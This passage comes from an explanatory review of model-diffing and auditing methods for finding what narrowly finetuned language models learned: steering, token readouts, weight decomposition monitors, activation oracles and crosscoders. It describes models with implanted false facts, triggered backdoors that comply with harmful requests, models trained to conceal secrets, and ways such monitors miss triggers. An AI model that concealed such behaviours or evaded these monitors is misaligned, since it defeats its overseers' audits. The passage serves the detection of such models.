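The exceptions were the OLMo submarine models trained on synthetic documents, which scored moderately high without any steering. These models mentioned submarines in only 1% to 2% of their answers to general prompts. At that rate, one or two of the investigator's 120 unsteered answers would mention them, and open requests such as "Tell me a story" may produce more. Even a low rate of mentions can therefore be enough to reveal the topic to an investigator who reads a lot of text. The team left these models and the matching Gemma models out of its main results because a correct guess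 about them might not depend on steering.

Investigators with only unsteered answers also had half as much text to read, which could have lowered their scores. To test this, the team ran another version with three steered and three unsteered answers per prompt, reducing the total to 120 answers. The scores were very similar to those from the full set, so the amount of text does not explain the advantage.

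Results were also very similar when investigators saw only steered answers. Ordinary answers for comparison apparently add little, perhaps because a language model can already recognise a normal answer to "Tell me a story". The team ran these last two versions at only one layer of the OLMo models.

### One scale for all variants

The coherence search gives each variant its own scale, which complicates comparisons. Suppose two variants carry the same quirk, but one stays coherent up to $\alpha = 2$ and the other only up to 0.5. The first is then steered at four times the scale and may well score higher, even if both vectors contain the same information.

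Szablewski and colleagues checked this by using one scale for all variants with the same quirk. High scores tended to fall when they used the smallest scale the search had found for any of these variants, and low scores did not rise when they used the largest. They take this as support for giving each variant its own scale.

The drop at the smallest scale shows that a high score depends partly on how strongly the model can be steered. The result at the largest scale is harder to interpret. The low-scoring vectors may have kept scoring low because they contain little about the quirk, in which case stronger steering would not help. But most variants no longer produce coherent text at that scale, so the investigators may have been reading gibberish, which could have kept the scores low whatever the vectors contained.

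Szablewski and colleagues describe this check as limited and informal. They say the variants' scores might differ partly because some variants tolerate more steering than others, and they leave the question to future work. A similarly informal check of the vector's source gave a clearer result. Taking the vector from the neighbouring position in the answer did not make steering much more successful.

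### Pushing a direction and using it

When steering works, it shows that the later layers turn the vector into text about the quirk's subject. This is stronger evidence than a token list, which depends only on how a decoder translates the vector. But steering shifts the activations much further than finetuning did, and does so at every position of every answer, so the model may never reach such a state without it.

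The model may also produce the behaviour differently when it isn't steered. Suppose finetuning on Italian recipes shifted all activations slightly towards food and added a separate mechanism that favours Italian dishes when a user asks what to cook. The mean difference over mostly unrelated text would contain the general shift but very little of the mechanism. Steering with this difference could fill a bedtime story with pasta, and the investigator would guess the behaviour correctly, but the model's recommendations might not depend on that direction at all.

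For the same reason, a failed attempt doesn't show that a model has no quirk. The mechanism could work on food prompts but leave too little trace in the average activation difference to steer with. Steering may also fail because the examiner chose the wrong layer, or because the text becomes incoherent before the subject appears.

Models can also learn to detect steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) finetuned seven models to report injected vectors. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from its training, but detection did not help the models resist steering.

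Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model uses it than adding more of it. Minder and colleagues did this on the finetuning documents of three small models with implanted false facts. At the middle layer, they replaced the part of each activation along the mean difference with the corresponding part from the reference model. All three models then predicted the documents less well, so they use the direction when processing text like their training data. Testing whether they also use it to give a user false baking advice would require removing the direction while the model responds to trigger prompts and measuring whether the quirk expression rate falls.

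## Experiments on narrowly finetuned models and the causes of their traces

Minder and colleagues applied token lists and steering, a combination they call the Activation Difference Lens, to 33 model organisms. They wanted to know whether an AI agent could use these readouts to work out what each model had learned. They also investigated why training on one subject changes a model's activations on text about other subjects.

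### The 33 models

The team made twenty of the models by finetuning four starting models on synthetic documents, once for each of five false facts. Two of the facts, about cakes and the ALS drug, came up earlier. The other three are that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022 (they rejected it), that Roman concrete grows stronger by absorbing methane from the air, and that programmers routinely write "ignore below" in their code to get messy sections past reviewers.

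Six models show emergent misalignment: training on bad advice in one field made them behave badly in other fields too. Turner and colleagues trained them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and material on extreme sports. One model acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data with no visible connection to it. The remaining six play a guessing game in which each gives the user hints about a secret word ("smile", "leaf" or "gold") without saying it.

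The models come from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and have between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Most were finetuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA did not cause the traces, which were slightly stronger when the team retrained three small models on three of the false facts by updating all the weights. After this retraining, Patchscope found relevant tokens in the finetuned Gemma 3 1B's activations even without subtracting the base model's activations.

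### How much of the trace the readouts recovered

Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens concerned the finetuning, depending on the kind of behaviour and the model. Each figure comes from the best of the first five token positions.

The trace continues beyond the first few tokens. In three small models implanted with false facts, the team measured it across the first 128 positions. Later positions generally carried less information, and the best position differed between models and between facts. When an agent saw readouts from only one position, its grades hardly varied among the first few positions but became more erratic at later ones.

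Whereas steering weakened at later layers, relevant tokens became more common towards the last one.

### What an agent could identify

The agent was GPT-5, working as a blinded investigator. It received the top 20 tokens from both Patchscope and the logit lens at each of the five positions. It also saw one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 test prompts, with each answer cut off after 200 characters. It could then send further prompts, each of which went to both the finetuned model and the reference model. Its instructions explained how to interpret the readouts and warned that the behaviour might be subtle or hidden, but gave no hint of the subject.

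For comparison, a black-box agent received nearly the same instructions, but not the token lists or steered text. It saw ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could query both models, so it also had a reference model.

Each agent investigated every model five times. GPT-5 mini, which was given the true behaviour, graded the agent's final description from 1 to 5, and the team averaged the grades.

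| Agent | Queries allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With readouts | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With readouts | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without readouts | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent's success came mostly from the readouts. It reached grade 2 on 27 of the 33 models without querying them, and on only three more with five queries. The black-box agent did best on the six secret-word models, whose replies openly reveal that they are playing a guessing game. These may make up nearly half of the 13 models on which it reached grade 2.

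The 1% is puzzling, because a single model out of 33 would already be 3%, but it may be a share of individual runs rather than models. The abstract's claim that the agent with readouts is over 30 times better at identifying specific details appears to come from dividing 30% by 1%. The 1% represents so few successes that one or two more would have lowered that ratio considerably.

The agent can earn a grade of 2 with a general answer, such as "business strategy" when the training documents are about rising productivity at Mercedes. For a model trained on bad medical advice, it only has to say that the training concerned medicine. Without queries, the agent noticed harmful training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six models with emergent misalignment.

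To earn a 4 on a false fact, the agent must state at least a tenth of the key facts exactly, or about a quarter of them in general terms. The cake description lists seven key facts, so naming the 450°F oven temperature alone would be enough.

In one description of a cake model, the agent mentioned "technical culinary instruction", recipe language and thermal techniques, and the description received a score of 3. An auditor who read it would know to ask about baking, but would still have to find out which advice was wrong.

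The advantage of the readouts does not depend on using GPT-5. The team repeated the investigations with Gemini 2.5 Pro and had three language models grade the results. Access to the readouts had the largest effect in a Bayesian regression on these grades. More queries also helped, and the two agents did not clearly differ.

GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model that does not reason at length before answering, gained even more from the readouts. With readouts and five queries, it reached grade 2 on 97% of the models, compared with 12% with 50 queries and no readouts. It reached grade 4 on 60%, twice GPT-5's share. But GPT-5 Chat investigated each model only once, and single grades reach a high threshold more easily than averages of five because they vary more.

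All 33 models had been finetuned, and the agents knew this, so the agents' grades do not measure how often an agent would describe a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### A more distant reference model

In their main experiments, Minder and colleagues used the chat model from which the finetuning started as the reference model. They also tried the pretrained base model, the version before chat training. With that reference, the activation difference combines the effects of chat training and false-fact training, and is much larger.

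One experiment replaced the exact starting model with an older related model for all five false facts, in both a small Qwen model and a small Llama model. The readouts then contained fewer relevant tokens, but the agents' grades did not differ significantly. An auditor without the exact starting model might therefore be able to use an older related one.

The team concludes that narrow finetuning leaves a much stronger trace than chat training does. They link this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. But these models also learned the false facts last, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of narrow data from the effect of recent data. A model that learned the false facts before its chat training might show a fainter trace.

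### Broader finetuning

The team compared three chat models with their pretrained versions to see what traces chat training alone leaves, using a public chat dataset as a stand-in for the developers' own data. Neither the token lists nor the steered text clearly exceeded the baselines, apart from the Chinese phrases in Qwen3 1.7B described earlier.

The measure may be part of the explanation. A judge can look for words related to baking, but chat training covers almost every subject, so very few words could count as evidence of it. For example, if chat training had taught a model to answer questions more fully, a list of 20 tokens would hardly reveal it.

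Three models from Cheng and colleagues fall between these extremes. They are versions of the image-processing model Qwen2.5 VL 3B, finetuned on questions about biomedical images, food or remote sensing. Their training samples resemble one another less than the false-fact documents do. The traces were almost absent, although steering still moved the text slightly towards the training data. Even so, an agent with the readouts and no queries clearly outperformed the black-box agent with 50 queries.

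That agent did worse when given five queries. It could send only text, so it tended to describe an image in words and ask the models to describe it back, and both gave much the same answer. In the transcripts, it often had the right idea after seeing the readouts but abandoned it during the conversation. The team found by hand that asking "Tell me about this image", with no image attached, often distinguished the two models. The original model usually refused, while the finetuned one often described the kind of image it had been trained on.

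### The overfitting explanation

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting, meaning that the model has adapted to its finetuning data in a way that makes it worse on other text. Every document in the cake dataset is about baking, so a model that always predicts text about baking does well on all of them. The finetuning data contains no other text on which this bias would make its predictions worse.

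A toy calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose that "cake" makes up 1% of the tokens in the baking documents and 0.01% of ordinary web text, and that the model initially gives it a probability of 0.01% in every context. Finetuning raises this to 1% everywhere and slightly lowers all other probabilities to keep the total at 100%.

The usual measure of prediction error is cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The loss per token falls by about 0.036 on the baking documents and rises by about 0.0095 on web text, because the model assigns too much probability there to a word that seldom appears.

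During narrow finetuning, only the first number matters. A model that raised the probability of "cake" only in texts about baking would gain the same 0.036, so training does not favour this more selective solution.

If half of the training text came from the web, a model that always predicts baking content would gain 0.036 on the baking half and lose 0.0095 on the web half, an average gain of about 0.013. A model that predicts it only when the text calls for it would gain 0.018 on average. Training on such a mixture should therefore favour the second kind of model. That model could still believe the false facts, but the activation difference on unrelated text would contain much less about cakes.

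### Removing the direction

If the explanation is correct, removing the shift should make the model worse at predicting its finetuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. The team could test both predictions.

To remove it, they use the replacement described earlier, in which the reference model supplies the part of the activation along the mean difference $\bar\delta$:

$$\tilde h_t = P\,h^{\text{reference}}_t + (I-P)\,h^{\text{finetuned}}_t, \qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

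The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$, and $I-P$ keeps the rest. For instance, let $\bar\delta$ point along the first of two coordinates. If the finetuned activation is (5, 2) and the reference activation is (3, 1), the result is (3, 2).

The team makes this replacement at every position and lets the remaining layers of the finetuned model run as usual. The causal effect on a set of texts $D$ is the change in loss:

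$$\Delta(D) = \mathcal{L}(D\text{, with }\tilde h) - \mathcal{L}(D\text{, unchanged})$$

A positive value means that the model predicts the text less well after the replacement. These are the signs the team expected and found, averaged over three false facts:

| Text | Expected | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning documents | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
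| Ordinary web text | Negative | Negative | Negative | Slightly positive |

Replacing part of an activation might change the loss whatever the direction, so the team needed a baseline. They ran the reference model on chat data, picked two token positions at random and subtracted one activation from the other, which gave a direction in which the model's activations vary. A random vector would have been a poor baseline because changes in most random directions may not affect the later layers. Across 64 of these activation differences, the average effect was generally close to zero.

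Gemma was the exception. Its baseline effects were higher, and on ordinary text the mean difference had about as large an effect as the baselines. The team's explanation is that finetuning moved Gemma's activations so far from the reference model's that mixing the two sets of activations does damage in any direction, which would hide any benefit from removing the shift. On the finetuning documents, however, the effect of the mean difference was still far above the baseline in Gemma too.

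The two negative results on web text are the most informative, since a replacement that merely disrupted the model would raise the loss. The replacement inserts the reference model's value at each token, so it removes both the constant shift and any change along the same direction that varies with the text, such as an additional shift when a document mentions ovens. The experiment therefore shows that the direction matters, but not how much of the effect comes from the constant shift.

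*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) gives evidence that a constant shift can be enough to produce a finetuned behaviour. It studies finetuned models that act on the consequences of facts scattered through their training data. In many published examples, LoRA finetuning had essentially added a constant steering vector that pushed the model towards a general concept. Training such a vector directly could also produce the same kind of generalisation, even for models with backdoors, which one would expect to need a change that is active only when the trigger is present.

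If the same is true of some of the false-fact models, the shift that an examiner reads on unrelated text may also help produce the behaviour. The earlier example of an Italian-food model, which has a readable shift but recommends food through a separate mechanism, would then be the less common case. Nobody has yet established this for the 33 models here.

### Mixing in unrelated text

Minder and colleagues tested the other prediction of the overfitting explanation by adding web text to the finetuning data. They kept all 40,000 false-fact documents and added 4,000 to 80,000 web samples, for ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2. They used three of the false facts (the cakes, the Kansas vote and the ALS drug) and the same three small models as in the causal test.

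A model that never learned the false fact would also leave no trace, so the researchers measured belief in the fact too. Their score is the average of three tests, in which the model chooses between a true and a false statement, answers open questions on the subject, and judges which of two descriptions of the world is more likely to be accurate.

Even the smallest amount of web text weakened the traces considerably. At a ratio of 1:1, no agent had an average score above 2 in any setting, so at best the agents could name a topic. At 1:2, steering barely moved the text towards the finetuning documents, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

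Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace at 1:0.1, but its belief in the false facts also fell, which may explain why the trace disappeared. Belief fell much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, so they are better evidence that a model can hold a false belief without that belief being constantly active.

Training on fewer documents had a similar cost. In Qwen3 1.7B, it weakened both the trace and the belief.

The team also repeated the causal test on the models trained at 1:2, and the effect on the finetuning documents was about half as large as before. This is a fairly strong result because these models had trained for three times as many steps and moved further from the reference model, which should make any replacement more harmful.

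On ordinary text, the effect was now slightly positive. The paper suggests that the direction had come to reflect the web text in the training data, so removing it did harm there too. The cause might also be the greater distance from the reference model, which is the paper's explanation for Gemma.

Mixing in general chat data was less effective for the models trained on bad advice. Retraining them with this data weakened the traces, but agents with the readouts still outscored the black-box agent with 50 queries. The models also remained misaligned, and how misaligned they were depended far more on the subject of the bad advice (finance was the worst and medicine the mildest) than on whether the training data included general chat.

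Minder and colleagues also tried a more direct remedy, using a method from Casademunt and colleagues that removes chosen directions from a model's activations throughout finetuning so that training cannot use them. They removed the directions of the five mean differences at the middle layer, but substantial traces remained. This fits the overfitting explanation, because as long as all the data concern one subject, the model benefits from representing that subject somewhere, and it can still use other directions and layers.

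The paper's claims about mixing became more cautious. The abstract in the conference listing describes mixing as "enough to remove this bias", while a later version changes this to "mostly remove" and adds that there may be further issues.

Later results on mixing are less consistent. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) decoded the cake models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained on synthetic documents, and found that 22.5% of tokens were relevant without mixing and 25.2% with it.

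### Test models and realistic ones

Minder and colleagues present their results partly as a warning, similar to Cloud and Slocum's, against treating narrowly finetuned models as realistic. An unwanted behaviour that arose during a company's more varied training would probably leave a weaker, more scattered trace, so a method that quickly identifies the cake model could fail on the models researchers ultimately want to check. The team advises anyone building a model organism to add as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour.

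Wang, Bau and Wallace use the warning to test model organisms. They count a high share of relevant tokens as a defect because, they argue, a realistic model would not reveal its training so easily. But they advise against mixing in chat data solely to remove the trace. Their own models, which have biases in medical reasoning, had almost no trace to remove, and adding chat data changed the style of the models' written reasoning.

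Another reason for caution is that language models did the grading at almost every stage. The model that judged token relevance was noisy and gave the same reference model slightly different scores across comparisons in the mixing experiment.

The three judges agreed most closely on the agents' descriptions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for token relevance and 0.55 for the Patchscope scale. The grades for these descriptions are therefore more reliable than the percentages of relevant tokens. However, all three judges applied the same rubric, so they could agree closely even if it was too generous.

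## Methods that compare outputs or weights, or train an interpreter

Minder and colleagues' mixing experiments showed that a false belief can remain in a model even when the activation difference no longer shows a trace of it. The belief must still be stored in the weights and affect the outputs in some contexts, so other teams look for it there. Some compare the outputs or weights of the original and finetuned models. Others train an interpreter for the suspect model's internals, or train the suspect model a little further and measure how quickly it learns.

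### Counting the tokens that finetuning raises

*Diff Mining* needs only the logits for the next token. The examiner takes about 1,000 samples of ordinary web text and runs both models on the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 contexts. For every context $x$ and every token $v$ in the vocabulary, she computes how far finetuning raised the logit:

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell^{\text{finetuned}}_v(x) - \ell^{\text{reference}}_v(x)$$

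In each context, she keeps the set $S(x)$ of the 100 tokens with the largest increases. A token's score is the number of contexts in which it made this set:

$$s(v) = \sum_x \mathbb{1}[v \in S(x)]$$

The output is a list of the 100 tokens with the highest counts. If the set were chosen at random, each token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would appear in it in 0.1% of contexts.

A token can score highly even if the model would almost never write it. Suppose finetuning raises the probability of "chocolate" in a text about tax law from one in ten million to one in a million. The model will still almost never write the word, but the word's logit has risen by about 2.3, roughly as much as if its probability had gone from 1% to 10%.

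Diff Mining also orders its steps differently from the Activation Difference Lens, which averages first and then decodes the average. Diff Mining ranks the tokens in each context and then combines the rankings. Even a very large change in one context adds only one to a token's count, so tokens with small, consistent changes rank above tokens with large, occasional ones.

For a cake model, "Technique" was in the set in 20.1% of contexts and "professionalism" in 17.4%, while "Frozen" ranked fifteenth. Much of this list reflects the solemn style of the training documents. For the cat-loving model, "cats" ranked first, at 11.7%.

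Diff Mining's developers compared it with the Activation Difference Lens on Qwen3 1.7B models finetuned on cake documents, with added web text ranging from none to twice the amount of cake documents. At every ratio, the judge marked more of Diff Mining's tokens as relevant, and an agent that saw them earned higher grades. This is the strongest result in Diff Mining's favour, because realistic finetuning data are mixed. But the comparison covers one behaviour in one small model, and the Activation Difference Lens's token lists came from the logit lens rather than the stronger Patchscope.

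A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B built for an auditing exercise. Its makers taught it 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, then trained it to hide them. One claim is that reward models penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin, and another is that they prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. The token "AI" appeared in the set in about 60% of contexts, "Kotlin" in 14.9% and "chocolate" in 12.5%. The developers found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims.

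However, they could see the list of claims when they matched the tokens. "Kotlin" would give an auditor a subject to ask about, but "Tech" and "population", which also count as hits, would suggest almost nothing. Eight of the top 50 or so tokens, including "aluminum" and "calcium", belong to a single claim about chemical elements.

The list also depends on the reference text. With multilingual text, "color" came first, which fits a claim about colour words in Spanish answers. With school mathematics problems, "odds" appeared on the list, which fits a claim about how to write probabilities. An examiner who used only English web text could have missed both.

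**Separating mixed topics.** When a model has learned several things, one list jumbles them together. *Diff Mining* therefore also describes a version based on non-negative matrix factorisation. The examiner builds a matrix $M$ with a row for each context and a column for each token, enters the largest logit increases and sets everything else to zero. She then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

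$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, a set of weights over tokens, and $W$ gives how strongly each topic appears in each context. The method works if different contexts bring out different parts of the training. For example, a recipe blog might raise the tokens "Cake" and "Bakery" together, and a software forum might raise "Script" and "Code".

The developers tried this with five topics on a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments. One topic contained "Cake", "culinary" and Chinese words for baking and cooking. Another contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", plus a stray "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments of capitalised words, such as "PLICATION", which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. The examiner has to choose the number of topics, and she cannot tell from the output that the capitals are a quirk of formatting.

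Diff Mining will probably miss a reaction that appears only after a rare string, since the reference text won't contain the string. It will probably also miss behaviours without a typical vocabulary and behaviours that consist of avoiding certain words, as will the token lists read from activations. Mixed training data can also add irrelevant words to the list. In many of the diluted models, pornographic words moved up the list, and the developers suggest that web text had brought back vocabulary that earlier training suppressed.

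### Asking a language model to compare answers

An examiner who cannot see any logits can still collect answers from both models and have a third model describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, do this with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots:

1. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers and notes which model shows each one.
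2. An embedding model turns these notes into vectors, with the models' names removed, and a clustering algorithm groups the notes that say similar things.
3. Gemini summarises each group as one hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
4. The hypothesis goes to whichever model most of the notes in the group named. The team drops groups in which neither model reaches 65%.

A judge then checks each hypothesis against answers to 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears, and accuracy is the share of those prompts on which it appears more strongly in the predicted model.

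The method worked on a version of Qwen 2.5 7B finetuned on risky financial advice. One hypothesis, that this model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). Unlike Minder and colleagues' token list for their financial-advice model, this hypothesis describes the behaviour as well as its subject. The comparison also showed that the finetuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496.

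The method that asks a model to describe differences in the answers failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B finetuned to assume that the user is a woman. Its hypotheses were that the finetuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and invented more facts. These differences were real, but they were side effects of the finetuning. A second method, which counts interpretable features in the answers, also missed the assumption.

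The team reread the answers and found that none stated the assumption. Only a small share of the prompts gave the model an occasion to reveal it, and even in those answers the assumption appeared rarely and inconsistently. A better comparison of the same answers would therefore not have helped much. The examiner needed different prompts, such as requests for advice on clothes or health, but she would have had to suspect something about gender to choose them.

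Rare triggers cause the same problem. If one prompt in 2,000 concerns the trigger topic, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none. Even if the sample contains one, a single note will probably not form a group. The method suits frequent changes that nobody thought to test for. When applied to two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it found an undocumented increase in tables in the newer one, and a direct count confirmed a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers.

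### Splitting the weight change into directions

The change in the weights is there whether or not any prompt brings out the behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take it apart with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{finetuned}} - W_{\text{reference}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The vectors $u_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and so are the vectors $v_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are positive or zero and run from largest to smallest. Applying the change to an input vector $a$ shows what each piece does:

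$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot a)\,u_i$$

The piece measures how much of the pattern $v_i$ the input contains, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$, and adds that amount to the output in the direction $u_i$. For example, suppose a change has one piece, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $\sigma = 5$ and $u = (1, 0)$. The input (3, 4) matches the pattern and adds (25, 0) to the output, while the input (4, −3) is at right angles to the pattern and adds nothing. If the pattern occurs only after a secret phrase, the model behaves normally until someone types the phrase, but $u$ can be found in the weights at any time.

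In each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan decompose the two matrices through which the attention and feed-forward parts write to the residual stream. They keep the 20 directions $u_i$ with the largest singular values from each matrix, which gives 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model.

**Monitoring prompts.** The directions are vectors without labels, so by themselves they don't tell anyone what the model learned. Zhong and Raghunathan mainly use them to watch incoming prompts. For every token, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the activation $h_t$ and each direction:

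$$c_{i,t} = \frac{h_t\cdot u_i}{\lVert h_t\rVert}$$

The method stores the lowest and highest values seen so far along each direction. If a prompt falls outside the range for any direction, the method raises an alarm and widens that range to include the prompt.

The false-alarm rate falls as harmless prompts accumulate. The $n$-th harmless prompt sets a new maximum on a given direction with probability $1/n$, and a new minimum with the same probability. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 prompts. The true rate should be lower, since one unusual prompt often sets records on several directions at once.

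The team tested the monitor on backdoored models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. On most of them, it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. On five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning data, it caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. BEAT, which uses only model outputs, caught 0.3% to 32% at a 2% false-alarm rate. Detection based on the size of the activation difference caught 11.5% to 97.4%, depending on the model.

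The monitor did much worse on one backdoored model, flagging 27% of its triggered prompts before the model answered and 67% after. Two of the trigger words were "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations, so the normal range probably already covered them. The monitor did much better with other trigger words. The paper's headline range of 93% to 100% excludes this model, although an attacker could choose common words on purpose. Each alarm also widens the normal range, so a second prompt with the same trigger may go unflagged unless someone acts on the first alarm.

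The monitor flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, but only 36% of questions about hazardous biology and computer security in Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget those subjects.

**Auditing with the same directions.** To find out what each direction represents, the team ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe the ten conversations most similar to each direction and the ten least similar. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 descriptions mentioned emojis, compared with one or two for each of the other models. On 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emojis in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

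Zhong and Raghunathan point out that such an audit can reveal only behaviours that occur in the conversations. If nobody has typed a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor still has a direction in the weights, but the most extreme conversations along that direction will be about something else. The monitor can also miss a behaviour that is present in every conversation. If a model flatters every user, the similarity to the flattery direction is always high, so no conversation stands out.

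**Keeping one direction.** *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses the same decomposition to modify the suspect model. Its method, SVD rank truncation, keeps only the component with the largest singular value in each matrix, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$, in the hope that this component carries the implanted behaviour and the rest carry unrelated changes. The method clearly outperformed earlier ones on the AuditBench models trained on synthetic documents, but stayed close to the baseline on those trained on transcripts. The paper takes its results as evidence that finetuning concentrates behaviour in few directions, but the transcript result suggests that this depends on how the model is trained. If a behaviour were spread over many directions, truncation would remove it along with the unrelated changes.

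The paper's other method, adversarial decoding, needs only output scores (logits). As the suspect model generates text, the method amplifies the differences between its logits and those of a reference model, so that the text includes tokens that would normally be too improbable to appear. This performed about as well as rank truncation and also worked without the original model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference instead. Like Diff Mining, adversarial decoding relies on small changes in the logits of improbable tokens, but it uses them to generate sentences. It should miss a behaviour that doesn't affect the logits until the trigger appears.

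### Activation oracles

Patchscope relies on a model's untrained ability to put an inserted vector into words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains a model for this task. An activation oracle is a finetuned copy of the reference model that takes activations and a question in ordinary language, and writes an answer.

The examiner runs the suspect on a prompt and collects activations $v_1, \dots, v_K$ from one layer. She then writes a prompt for the oracle that gives the number of the layer, $K$ question marks as placeholders, and her question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After an early layer of the oracle, she adds one collected activation to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder:

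$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

This gives every added vector the length of the activation it joins, so nobody has to search for a good scale, as Patchscope requires.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about a conversation's system prompt, such as what tone the assistant was told to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received, and researchers can make any number of these examples from any text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one. All the training activations came from the unmodified model, so the oracle first received activations from a finetuned model during the tests.

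The main tests used models that conceal information. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B played the secret-word guessing game, and the oracle named the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, against 52%. The oracle also beat the earlier activation methods at identifying which gender a model assumed its user was. Ordinary chat made up 90% of the training data for the word and gender models, so these results probably don't depend on the strong trace that training only on narrow data leaves.

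Simpler methods were competitive. The best method without access to activations was to have the suspect model continue a user message beginning with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tests.

In all three tests, the researchers knew what kind of secret to ask about. They wrote two questions for each test and used the one that did better on separate validation prompts. The gender models come from the same set as the model whose subject Kempf and colleagues failed to discover by comparing answers, but the oracle's question already mentioned that subject.

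In a more open-ended test, agents investigated six models finetuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice mixed with an equal amount of chat data. The agents used either the token lists and steered text of the Activation Difference Lens or the oracle's description of the same difference vectors, given in answer to "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" They earned an average grade of about 2 out of 5 with either method, which corresponds to identifying the subject of the training. Only one of the six models was misaligned outside that subject, so higher grades may not have been possible.

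To check that an oracle does more than reconstruct the prompt, the team finetuned models on the tastes of 100 invented people. They then gave a model the prompt "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food or sport. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The finetuned open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so their oracles recovered only a small part of what the models had learned.

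An oracle's wrong answers look the same as its right ones. Karvonen and colleagues report frequent wrong guesses, and they did not train their oracles to express uncertainty. As with Patchscope, even a tiny, meaningless difference is scaled to full length before the oracle receives it, and the oracle will still describe something. An oracle is also likely to miss a behaviour that leaves no trace in the activations it receives, such as a backdoor when the examiner's prompt lacks the trigger.

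### Delta-Crosscoder

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, in which each feature has a single strength $z$ but a separate direction for each model. A feature that matters in only one model shows what changed. In narrow finetuning, however, the changed features contribute so little to the activations that the crosscoder uses its limited number of active features to represent what the models share.

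Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for changes and add a penalty for failing to predict the activation difference from this part alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (h^{\text{finetuned}} - h^{\text{reference}}) - (D_{\text{finetuned}} - D_{\text{reference}})\,z_\Delta \big\rVert^2$$

Here $z_\Delta$ holds the strengths of the reserved features, and the matrices $D$ hold their directions in each model. The training text includes answers that both models wrote to general prompts, because finetuning is more likely to show in a model's own answers than in web text. The examiner inspects the three features whose directions are longest in the finetuned model relative to the reference, reading the passages that most activate each feature and using the features for steering.

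The team found a feature that controlled the implanted behaviour in all ten of their test models. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features found one in six of the models, and simpler versions found one in four or five. For the cake model, the passages were about baking, butter and 450°F, and steering with the feature made even the unmodified model produce text endorsing the false oven temperature. As a check for false positives, the team applied the method to two identical copies of a model, and no feature stood out.

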